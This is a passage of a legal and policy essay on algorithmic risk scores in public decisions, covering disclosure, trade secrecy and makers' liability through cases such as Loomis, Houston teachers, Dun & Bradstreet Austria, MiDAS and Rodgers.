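- for which groups the tool does badly or has not been tested

Even this modest statement is more than some officials get. The caseworkers in Douglas County, for example, often had to guess which records their tool used. With such a statement, an officer who reads that an applicant has just left hospital would know whether the score could have reflected that.

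The officer's own duty is to find out about the applicant, and a score does not excuse her from making an obvious phone call. She should also report mistakes, because the authority can see a pattern only if someone collects them. *How AI could rewrite homelessness law*, an article by the housing solicitor Bains, proposes that councils set out how they retain responsibility when they use AI. For the duty to inquire, this would mean naming somebody who receives those reports and can suspend the tool. If the officer asks that person how often the score is wrong and nobody at the council knows, she has done what she reasonably can but the council has not, and it would be unwise to let her keep relying on the score.

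## What the affected person can learn and challenge

An authority may know exactly how often its tool is wrong and still tell nothing to the people it scores. When the tool is wrong about one person, that person is usually the one who notices. Accountability in Bovens's sense needs a court, an ombudsman or another forum to demand an explanation, and such bodies seldom act until somebody complains.

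Suppose the woman wrongly flagged under the looser cut-off scored high because the authority's records list four addresses for her in one year, three of which belong to somebody with the same name. If nobody tells her about the score, she will probably take the demand for documents as routine. If she learns only the score, she cannot find the wrong addresses. If she also sees the addresses, she can have them corrected, but she still does not know whether they raised her score or whether the score influenced the officer who stopped her benefit. Courts have disagreed about how much of this someone in her position may learn when the maker says its method is a trade secret.

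### A secret score at sentencing

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016, prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a pre-sentence report with scores from COMPAS, a tool the company Northpointe had designed to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. COMPAS rates people from 1 to 10 on three kinds of reoffending risk, and it rated Loomis high-risk on all three. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

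Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and did not reveal how it weighted the factors. Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, because defendants are entitled to a sentence based on accurate information. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge imposed a death sentence based partly on information that the defence never saw.

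The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the comparison because Loomis had the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including twelve arrests, and he could correct any wrong answer or argue that other facts made the scores inaccurate. This protected him against wrong data but not against a bad calculation. Neither he nor the judge knew how much weight his arrests carried, so he could hardly show that it was too much.

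The dispute over gender shows how secrecy affected the case. Loomis said that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that COMPAS only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court never determined which was true, but held that COMPAS could take gender into account because this made the scores more accurate. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". Neither side's lawyers could answer many questions about how it worked, and the court had refused, over her objection, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

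### The five warnings

The court did limit how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and a score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every pre-sentence report with COMPAS scores must warn that:

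- the maker has kept secret how it weights the factors and calculates the scores
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring
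- the tool was meant for corrections staff, not for sentencing

The case itself gives some reason to doubt that warnings work, though one case cannot show how judges generally respond. Loomis's report already said that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use the scores for sentencing anyway, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation.

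The new warnings also omit the size of the possible error. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate minority defendants does not know whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or as a 4. In the benefits example, 72% of the flags were wrong. An officer would learn far more from that figure than from a warning that "some flags may be wrong," which would also be true if only 2% were.

The requirement of independent reasons is stricter, but easy to meet, because judges consider criminal history anyway. The sentencing judge later explained that the COMPAS scores had reinforced a view based on Loomis's record and the seriousness of the crime. COMPAS scores are calculated largely from criminal history, so some agreement between the scores and the record was to be expected.

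Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. An appeal court will often struggle to tell whether a judge relied on a score or only considered it. Loomis's judge said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores, and the Supreme Court accepted this and upheld the sentence, although the judge had never seen the five warnings. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had not mentioned COMPAS, so the score may not have made the sentence any harsher. But a defendant whose judge did rely on the score would have trouble proving it unless the judge admitted it.

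Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect due process. Equivant, which sells COMPAS, presented the ruling in its notice *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* as confirmation that Wisconsin could keep using the tool.

### Scores that the school district could not check

A federal judge in Texas was less willing to accept a score that nobody could check. From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that compares the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. SAS divided each teacher's result by its margin of statistical error, and anyone below −2 fell in the lowest band. An expert saw no meaningful difference between a teacher at −2.01 and one at −1.99, but they were in different bands. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective,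 and judged head teachers by that goal. Between 20% and 25% of those teachers left each year.

The teachers' union sued, and *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a decision of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, describes how little anyone could verify. SAS kept its software secret from both the district and the teachers. The district never audited the scores and admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher could. If the district found a mistake, it would not promptly correct it, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change all the other teachers' ratings.

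The judge followed *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982). Two air traffic controllers had been dismissed over drug tests, and an appeal court overturned the dismissals because the urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. The judge held that Houston's general explanations of EVAAS were not enough for the teachers, just as a description of the laboratory's general methods had not been enough for the controllers. The district replied that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The judge wrote that it "beggars belief" that an officer would freely disregard the score by which the district defined ineffective teachers.

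The district asked the judge to rule for it without a trial. He did so on every claim except the one about fair procedure, which could go forward. He did not find that any score was wrong, order SAS to reveal anything, or ban EVAAS. He used "accurate" to mean only that SAS had calculated a score correctly from the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether EVAAS measured good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". A teacher might therefore have a right to check the calculation behind a score, but no right to make the district replace a poor measure with a better one.

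The two sides settled in October 2017, so the claim never went to trial. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (American School & University, 2017) reports that the district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. The teachers' national union, the AFT, described the agreement more cautiously, saying that it restricted the use of such scores and set up a panel of staff and managers to advise on appraisal. In *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, the education historian Ravitch (2017) reproduced a statement that the agreement in practice ended dismissals based on such scores, because the district had no contractor "willing or able to meet" the court's standard.

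The Houston judge cited *Loomis* as a case about a "non-determinative factor", which explains much of the difference between the two rulings. Another difference is that Loomis could check his list of arrests, whereas a Houston teacher could not see the statewide test results that her score depended on. Neither public body had established for itself that its tool worked, a failure that also led to South Wales Police losing the *Bridges* case.

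### A €10 phone contract

Loomis and the Houston teachers had to base their claims to information on a general guarantee of fairness. The GDPR explicitly gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, so European courts have argued about what this information must contain.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025, began when a phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The agency sent nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the agency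 had done enough.

CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert. The expert concluded that CK needed at least her own data, the formula, the value given to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also said the agency should give her a list of scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could test its answer.

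The Court of Justice instead held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that they can give their side and contest the decision. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because an ordinary person could not understand the result from either. A company must give this explanation even if its model is complicated. The court suggested that, for a credit score, it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the score it sent CK and the one that had lost her the contract.

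The woman with the wrong addresses could use an explanation of this kind. Suppose the authority writes to her that she scored 71, that anyone above 60 faces a review, and that she would have scored 52 with one address instead of four. She can see at once what went wrong. A formula with 40 weights might contain the same information, but she would have to work it out. She cannot tell from the letter whether four addresses ought to add 19 points, or whether the letter is true. CK had received an explanation that did not fit the facts, so someone with access to the model sometimes has to check the explanation.

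Dun & Bradstreet said that trade secrets prevented it from telling CK more. The Court of Justice held that a company that claims this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that a country may not decide the outcome in advance in this way.

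The judges said less about how to do the weighing. It must be proportionate, and it should not leave the person knowing nothing. One possible model is the EU's directive on trade secrets. In lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets, it lets a court limit access to documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side as well as the lawyers. The Court of Justice did not say whether CK had to be in such a group. A court could apparently read the secrets itself and tell her only part of what it found.

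### From Luxembourg to the national courts

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), responded within two weeks with a circular telling the credit industry that a general description of the method would probably not be enough, that each explanation must fit the individual case, and that the authority could impose fines. noyb (2025), a privacy campaign group, published a decision in which the authority found that the maker of a score and the energy supplier that used it had both breached their duties to inform a customer. A council that buys a score should therefore not assume that it can refer claimants to the maker.

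A regional court in Bavaria, LG Bayreuth, went furthest in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), which concerned a woman whom several banks had refused small loans. The court rejected the credit agency's trade secrecy claim and ordered it to state, for each score it had sent out, what the score would have been without each item of data. If removing several similar items one at a time made no difference, the agency had to state what the score would have been without all of them.

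Testing entries one at a time can miss errors that change a score only in combination. Suppose a tool adds 20 points if a claimant has reported any change late, and the woman's file wrongly shows two late reports. Removing either one leaves her score at 71, so a letter based on separate tests would tell her that neither mattered. Removing both lowers her score to 51, below the cut-off.

The Bayreuth court also presumed that customers who pay for a score rely on it, unless the agency shows otherwise. Higher courts in Bavaria have been less favourable to the person. OLG Nürnberg (2025) put the burden of proof on the person, reasoning that the agency cannot see how its customers make their decisions either. OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) likewise required the person to show that a decision rested decisively on the score before a court could forbid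 the scoring. OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) held that merely calculating a score or passing it on is not enough. All three were notices that the court intended to dismiss an appeal, not final judgments.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, takes a similar view. A man asked a credit agency in April 2021 for information about his data, and it emerged that a mail-order company had looked up his credit rating two years earlier. A lower court held that the agency owed him an explanation because such ratings were a decisive factor in how the agency's customers treated people. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned this ruling on 11 June 2026. It said the agency owed an explanation only if the score had played a decisive role in a concrete decision that significantly affected the man,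 and the lower court had not established that there was one. The court had already ruled in December 2025 that the mere possibility of such a decision is not enough (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2025). That ruling also gave some help to people seeking explanations, because it held that a company does not automatically end a dispute by sending a fuller answer later if the regulator still considers that answer incomplete.

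The Austrian view follows from *SCHUFA*, which made everything depend on how strongly the recipient draws on the score. But people may now have to prove that a score was decisive before anyone must explain it, and without an explanation they may be unable to prove it. Bank customers could then get no useful explanation from either the bank or the credit agency, a gap that *SCHUFA* was meant to close and that Blasek (2025) sets out in conference slides. (Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation, which can apply even when a person takes the decision.)

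Reliance should be easier for a benefit claimant to prove than for a bank customer. If a council's written policy requires extra evidence for high-risk claims, the policy shows that the risk band led to the demand for it. Under the British schemes, however, claimants never learn their risk band.

### The case for secrecy

Makers have good reasons for secrecy. A company that has spent years developing a model may lose its customers if competitors can copy it. The Houston judge agreed that due process did not entitle the teachers to "put SAS out of business". Blasek notes that Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014, under an earlier law, that a score's formula, weights and comparison groups were trade secrets. Checking one person's score can also require revealing data about others, as with the list of scores that CK's expert wanted.

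Agencies have a further reason to keep the workings of fraud tools secret. If claimants knew that a model flagged declared savings above £5,900, dishonest ones would declare £5,800. This argument is stronger when people can change the data a tool uses. It hardly applies to COMPAS, because offenders cannot change how often the police arrested them in the past, but it has some force for a benefits tool that uses what claimants report about themselves.

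Even a plain explanation can reveal a tool's method. If a tool adds up points, a letter of the kind the Bayreuth court ordered shows how many points each item added. A competitor who collected a few dozen such letters could reconstruct much of the tool. Makers of such simple tools can fairly complain that the courts are in effect ordering them to disclose the formula, although a competitor could probably build a simple tool without their help.

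These reasons do not justify hiding from a claimant that a score exists or what data about her went into it. They are also weak grounds for refusing to show the model to an independent expert who must keep it confidential.

### Three remedies compared

| | Explanation to the person | Confidential access for a court or expert | Ban on scores that outsiders cannot examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes it can reveal | Wrong or outdated data about the person | Faulty calculations, unreasonable weights, untrue explanations | None directly, but it stops officials from relying on unchecked scores |
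| Main weakness | The person cannot check the model | Expensive, and the person has to trust the expert | The authority may lose a useful tool |
| Effect on the maker | Some of the method may leak out | The secret is fairly safe | The maker can keep the secret but may lose the sale |

Explaining the score to the affected person is the least expensive remedy and the only one that uses what she knows about her own life. She could notice, for example, that three of the addresses recorded as hers belong to somebody else, which an expert studying the model would not.

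Expert access is better for finding faults in the model, but code alone may not be enough. In the Houston case, the expert said that checking the scores would also require the equations, decision rules and assumptions. Few people would pay an expert thousands of pounds to contest a €10 phone contract or one demand for payslips, so it would make more sense for an expert to examine the tool once on behalf of all 250 flagged claimants.

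The Houston judge favoured a version of the ban. When an authority bases high-stakes decisions on a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret protected. This puts the burden on the authority, which chose the tool, and gives makers a commercial reason to allow inspection. A ban might also block some secret tools that do good. Researchers can measure that good without seeing the weights, as trials of child protection scores have shown. But trials measure average results, so a teacher facing dismissal can't use them to check whether her own score is right.

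The ban is therefore easiest to defend where the score could lead to someone losing a job, a home or their liberty and the maker refuses even confidential inspection. It would be excessive where the score is used only to choose whom to telephone about a claim. Under such a rule, Northpointe would have had to show its weights to a court-appointed expert, or the judge would have had to sentence Loomis without the scores. The judge said the sentence would have been the same without them.

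## Whether the maker of the score can be made to pay

Someone who shows that a score was wrong may win a fresh decision, but that does not compensate her for the weeks she spent in custody or the home she lost while her benefit was stopped. In England, courts can award damages on judicial review only if the authority has also committed a private wrong, such as negligence. She may therefore want to sue the maker, especially if the mistake was in the model. She then needs a law that lets people sue over a score, and an answer to the maker's argument that an official made the decision.

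### A murder three days after release

On 5 April 2017, New Jersey police arrested Jules Black on a charge of possessing a gun as a convicted felon. A court released him the next day without requiring bail money. Three days later he allegedly murdered Christian Rodgers. Black had a low score on the PSA, the bail tool that researchers tested in Dane County, and Rodgers's mother, June, said the score was why Black had been free. American law protects judges from being sued over their rulings. June sued the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which had developed the PSA, under a New Jersey statute that makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless.

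She lost in *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation* (2019), in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey. The judge held that the PSA was not a product, because it was neither a physical object nor similar to one and the foundation did not distribute it commercially. The judge classed it as information and guidance, which American law protects as free speech. The judge added that the claim would have failed anyway for lack of proximate cause, the rule that limits liability for the remote consequences of an act. The PSA "merely informs" the decisions of New Jersey judges, who must consider many other things and can reject the recommendation based on it.

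The appeal court upheld the dismissal in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) only because the PSA was not a product. It did not decide whether the judge's discretion broke the chain of causation between the score and the murder, so the trial court's view on that point carries less weight than it might seem to.

The case also leaves open claims against other makers. June Rodgers did not dispute on appeal that the foundation had not distributed the PSA commercially. A company that sells fraud scores to councils plainly distributes them commercially, though it could still argue that a score is only information. The courts also did not consider whether the foundation had been negligent, because Rodgers accepted that her other claims depended on her defective-product claim.

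### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the claimant need not prove that the maker was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Tools already on the market stay under the old rules, though a substantial update can bring them under the new ones. Member states must put the directive into national law by the same date. Fewer than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished.

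Makers can argue that the software is a product but the score is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. A much like argument worked in New Jersey. A claimant can reply that the directive covers software because running it can cause damage, and that calculating a wrong score is a fault in how the software runs. This reply is strongest against a firm that sells or rents a scoring program to an authority. It is weaker against a company that calculates the scores itself and sends customers only the results, because the directive does not cover services as such. Data protection law has almost the opposite gap, because it often does not cover firms that only supply software.

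An even larger obstacle for most people is the list of harms for which the directive pays.

| What follows a wrong score | Can the person claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A man released on a low score kills someone | Yes, for the death |
| A woman develops a medically recognised depression after losing her benefit | Yes, for the illness and the losses it causes |
| She loses the benefit but stays healthy | No, this is purely economic loss |
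| The tool scores her higher because of her ethnicity | No, discrimination is not enough by itself |
| A man spends three weeks in jail because of a high score | Only if he is also injured or becomes ill |

The directive thus helps people harmed after a score that was too low far more than people whose own scores were too high. A company that may have to pay for a death after a low score, but not for a needless detention after a high one, has a financial reason to lower the cut-off so that more people count as dangerous.

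People who suffer the other harms must claim under other laws, which the directive leaves in place. For example, the GDPR gives people a right to compensation when someone breaks its rules, which can cover financial loss and distress.

The directive makes a claim much easier to prove for people whose harm is on the list. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The maker can then try to prove otherwise. Loomis had no such help when he could not find out how COMPAS weighted his arrests.

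A maker also cannot avoid liability by attaching warnings to an unsafe product. Under the directive, safety depends on how people can be expected to use a product, including when their concentration lapses. Its example is someone operating machinery, but an official who trusts a score too much after reading forty files is in a similar position.

Proving a defect would still be hard. Under the directive, a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, can be defective if it fails to do so, and a bail score has a similar purpose. But a low score may have been correct even if the person went on to commit a crime, whereas a smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire has plainly failed. If a tool predicts that 20 in every 1,000 low-risk people will commit a violent crime, and 20 do, the prediction was accurate, and no victim can prove a defect from their own case. If 60 do, something is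 probably wrong with the tool, but the victims need figures for the whole group to show it.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Most people harmed by a benefits tool lose money, and in the United States some of them have sued under the Constitution, which forbids the government to take property without a fair procedure. The most detailed litigation concerned the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency began using in October 2013. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, explains that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion after the recession, and that auditors thought it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

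MiDAS compared people's benefits with their earnings. The agency had only quarterly earnings, so the software spread them evenly over 13 weeks. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a 2023 appeal, the dissenting judge imagined a woman who claims benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. The software would count that as $100 a week for the whole quarter, so she would appear to have been working in January while claiming to be unemployed.

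The software then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud, as did failing to reply. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), an earlier appeal in the same case, many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used, and no human took part in the finding. A review of 22,000 findings concluded that 93% involved no fraud. Carr puts the number wrongly accused at about 40,000. The state seized people's tax refunds and part of their wages, and some of them lost their homes or went bankrupt.

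For nearly two years, no official reviewed MiDAS's output before it became a finding of fraud, so the output was not an intermediate score. This should have made the lawsuit easier, because the makers could argue only that the agency had chosen to run the system this way, not that an official had read each file and agreed.

### Consultants, programmers and managers

In 2019 the appeal court let the claim about unfair procedure go ahead, taking the claimants' account as true. It also rejected the attempt to blame the software, remarking that "MiDAS did not create itself". By 2021 the defendants included two contractors and five agency employees. A third contractor, SAS, the company behind Houston's teacher scores, was no longer a defendant. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, records what each defendant said.

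| Defendant | Defence | Outcome in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| CSG, the consultants who managed the project | The agency had the final say | Claim continued |
| FAST, which built the system | It followed the agency's instructions in good faith | Claim continued |
| Sharon Moffett-Massey, agency director from 2014 | She knew of no problems, and staff had found no rule against automatic decisions | Claim continued |
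| Stephen Geskey, head of policy | He had advised against the rules for finding fraud, and nobody listened | Claim continued |
| Shemin Blundell, head of restitution and collections | Her work had nothing to do with these findings | Claim dismissed |
| Doris Mitchell, bankruptcy unit manager | She did not know the findings were automatic | Claim dismissed |
| Debra Singleton, head of overpayment collection | She could not stop collection and had not heard of the 93% | Claim dismissed |

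Several of these defences may well have been true. Thompson's problem of many hands can arise without anyone lying. Singleton's staff collected debts that somebody else had established, and told callers who disputed a debt to hang up and ring another number.

The contractors had done more than supply a program. CSG helped write the tender, which required a system that could decide every kind of issue "without staff intervention". It also recommended spreading earnings over the quarter when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. But CSG had urged the agency to make the questionnaire say clearly that it was about fraud, which the agency did not do. FAST produced the letter templates and had promised in its contract to comply with federal and state law.

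Both companies argued that they could be liable only if they had some control over the state's decisions. The judge applied a broader test, under which a company can be liable if the officials' actions were foreseeable. He relied on *Warner*, a 1997 case in which a probation department recommended that an offender attend Alcoholics Anonymous, whose meetings had religious content. The department was liable even though a judge made the order, because judges naturally adopt such advice without investigating the programme themselves.

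The judge thought the case against FAST was weaker than the one against CSG, because FAST may have had little influence on the agency's policies. He still rejected FAST's good-faith defence. That defence protects companies that relied on the law as it stood, and Michigan law already required claims to be examined by the agency's "representatives", which clearly did not include a computer program.

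The ruling meant that a jury could find the contractors liable. It did not mean that they were.

### Who paid in the end

American officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, the appeal court granted this immunity to Moffett-Massey and Geskey by two votes to one. The majority agreed that it made no sense to let a computer program decide whether people had intended to commit fraud. But the trial judge had refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected, so only four people's cases remained. The state had sent each of them notices that gave 30 days to object, and it took their money months or years later. No earlier case clearly showed that this procedure was unlawful.

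The dissenting judge thought the harm occurred when the software found the four guilty, because many people learned of the finding only when the state took their money. She believed a jury should have heard the case.

Private contractors do not get qualified immunity, so the claims against CSG and FAST survived the appeal. The four claimants then settled with both companies. InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* reports that both said they would clearly have won at trial, and that FAST said the claimants had conceded it was not responsible. After more than six years of litigation, no court had decided whether a maker must pay for what MiDAS did.

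The larger sum came from the state, in a separate lawsuit, *Bauserman*. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the Michigan Supreme Court had found the claimants entitled to compensation, and that the state then agreed to pay $20 million. An earlier ruling had excluded anyone who first lost money before 9 March 2015. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that this left 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 claimed. They received an average of about $6,200 each before legal fees, which was more than the state had taken from them. They made up only about 8% of the 40,000, though the state had also repaid some money earlier.

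The contractors' settlement was less than 1% of the state's, but it covered only four people, so the difference does not measure the contractors' share of the blame. The difference does suggest that a maker has little to fear from claimants who must sue one at a time. Taxpayers bore most of the cost, and the managers who had approved the system paid no damages.

### Agents and careless referees

A claimant may do better by arguing that the maker did part of the authority's job. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in California, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1.50am, less than an hour after he had applied. He argues that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge let much of the case proceed, because American discrimination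 law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. Unlike a spreadsheet, Workday's software allegedly did part of the employers' job by rejecting some candidates and passing on others.

The ruling decided only whether Mobley's case could go ahead. Its reasoning would not apply to a tool that only displays a number, but it might apply to one that decides which applications an official sees. In the public sector, this reasoning would also create a problem for the authority. A claimant who argues that the maker was the authority's agent must show that the authority handed over part of its task, which is close to what she must show to prove improper delegation. An authority that blames the maker for choosing whom to reject therefore also admits that it may not have made the decision itself.

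In the English negligence case *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), an insurance company gave a former salesman such a bad reference that another insurer would not take him on. The House of Lords held that the company owed him a duty to take care over the reference, although he had lost only money and the other insurer had been free to ignore it. A risk score is rather like a reference, since one party assesses a person and another makes the decision. But Guardian had employed Spring, whereas the maker of a fraud score has usually never dealt with the claimant. English courts are reluctant to make companies pay for strangers' financial losses, and a claimant would have to persuade them that the maker had taken on some responsibility towards the people it scored.

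In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published a non-binding legal statement on liability for AI harms. The taskforce starts from the fact that software is not a legal person, so ordinary rules, such as those on negligence, determine which people or companies are liable. A maker cannot escape liability by blaming its model, but it can still argue that it owed the claimant no duty of care.

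Spanish law lets people sue the state without first identifying the official at fault. Police there use VioGén, a system run by the Interior Ministry, to score the danger to women who report violence by a partner. In 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a national court, ordered the ministry to pay €180,000 to the family of a woman whose husband had killed her after police assessed her risk as low. The court held the ministry liable even though a judge had also refused her a protection order. The family did not have to choose between suing the designers of the score and the officers who used it, because the ministry was responsible for both. If a private company had supplied VioGén, the state would still have been the natural body to sue, and whether the company had to share the compensation would have depended on its contract with the state.

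### Would the official have decided the same way anyway?

When an official makes the final decision, a claimant who sues the maker must first show that the score made a difference. Suppose judges release 70 out of 100 defendants like Black when they see no score, and 80 when they see a score that is wrongly low. If the score never leads a judge to detain someone who would otherwise have gone free, it caused ten of the 80 releases, or 12.5%. Civil courts usually require the claimant to show that the score more likely than not caused the release. On these figures alone, the family of anyone harmed by one of the 80 would lose, even if that defendant was one of the ten released because of the score.

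If judges without a score had released only 30, the score would account for 50 of the 80 releases, or 62.5%. Every family could then win, including those whose attacker would have been released anyway. A randomised trial can supply such figures. The one in Dane County would have helped the foundation, because the recommendation had little influence on the judge.

Evidence about the particular official can be better than an average. Loomis's judge said that the score had not changed the sentence, and a maker would welcome a statement like that. But an official defending a decision has reasons to say so whether or not it is true.

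### Does the official's decision break the chain?

Even when a score changes an official's decision, its maker can escape liability if the law treats that decision as an independent cause of the harm. The trial judge in *Rodgers* thought that a judge's discretion blocked liability "in every case". The Michigan judge asked whether the official's act was foreseeable. The EU directive does not reduce a maker's liability when a third party's act also contributed to the damage, but the claimant must still link the damage to a defect.

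Whether the maker could foresee that officials would rely on its score is the better starting point. Makers sell scores for officials to rely on, and a maker that promises to save staff time should expect staff to spend less time on each file. The argument that an official was free to disagree is also too broad, because it would protect a maker that knew its software was miscalculating and said nothing.

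But if foreseeability alone were enough for liability, makers would pay for too much. Some officials will misread documents, and a company that causes 180 needless reviews can foresee that a few will go wrong, but it would be odd to treat every such mistake as the company's fault. Unlimited liability could also drive makers out of a market that TransUnion left merely because it was unprofitable.

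A fairer test would be whether the official could have been expected to notice what was wrong with the score. June Rodgers complained that the PSA ignored gun possession, but Black had been arrested for having a gun, so the judge deciding on his release could take that into account. Because the omission was visible, there is a good case that the judge's decision replaced the score. In Allegheny County, by contrast, call screeners resisted some of the miscalculated scores but had no way to find the glitch behind them. When an official follows a score with a hidden fault like that, the decision does not correct the maker's mistake and should not excuse it.

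This test fits *Warner*, where the judge would not normally have looked into what happened at the meetings. It also fits the research on automation bias, because it does not require officials to catch errors that people in their position usually miss. Its weakness is that makers would benefit from telling officials about every limitation, including those a busy officer cannot act on. A court would have to ask whether the officer could realistically have used the information. The EU directive takes the same approach, since warnings do not excuse an unsafe product under it.

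The maker would not have to pay alone. As the Michigan judge noted, a defendant does not escape liability because others also contributed to the harm. An authority that never asked for an error rate and an officer who never opened the file may have contributed as much as the company that wrote the software.

The woman whose benefit an officer stopped after misreading her papers would probably get nothing from the maker under this test. Without the flag, nobody would have reviewed her claim, and the flag was wrong if the four addresses in her record raised her score. But the officer had papers on the desk showing that she was entitled to the money. Her case against the maker would be much stronger if the officer had stopped the benefit because the software reported a second income she never had, and nothing in the file could have revealed the mistake. She would still need a law that covers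 lost money, and the EU directive does not.

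## Which duties fall on makers and authorities before a score is used

Courts mostly deal with a score after a decision has gone wrong. Governments have begun to write rules that require somebody to test a tool, document it and justify its use before any official sees a score. These rules have to define which tools they cover. A score that an official reads before deciding is a borderline case, and the European Union, the United States and Canada define coverage differently.

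### The EU's exemption for preparatory tools

The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" tools. Annex III lists the uses that make a tool high-risk, including judging people's eligibility for public benefits, their risk of reoffending, and their visa and asylum applications. Article 6(3) lets makers exempt a listed tool if it does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for somebody else's assessment.

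SCHUFA argued that its score only prepared a bank's decision, and makers could try the same argument here. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define preparatory tasks narrowly. A tool that shows an official the relevant law is preparatory because it gives only general information, but one that evaluates the case at hand or recommends a result is not. Software that sorts a visa applicant's documents into folders performs a narrow procedural task. Scoring or ranking the documents goes beyond that because it involves assessing their value.

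Most risk scores would not qualify for an exemption under Article 6(3), which excludes listed tools that profile people. A fraud score for benefit claimants profiles them by using personal data to predict how reliable their claims are, whereas a customs tool that rates containers by route and contents evaluates goods.

The European Commission reasons that a tool is high-risk because of its purpose, so the classification stays the same when an official reviews the output. Under the GDPR and the UK's Articles 22A to 22D, by contrast, meaningful human involvement can take a decision outside their safeguards. According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London councils, the UK's earlier version of Article 22 therefore gave organisations an incentive to add a person to the process.

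The Commission would also treat linked tools as one if their combined output materially influences a decision, so a maker could not avoid the rules by selling one program that gathers facts and another that ranks people.

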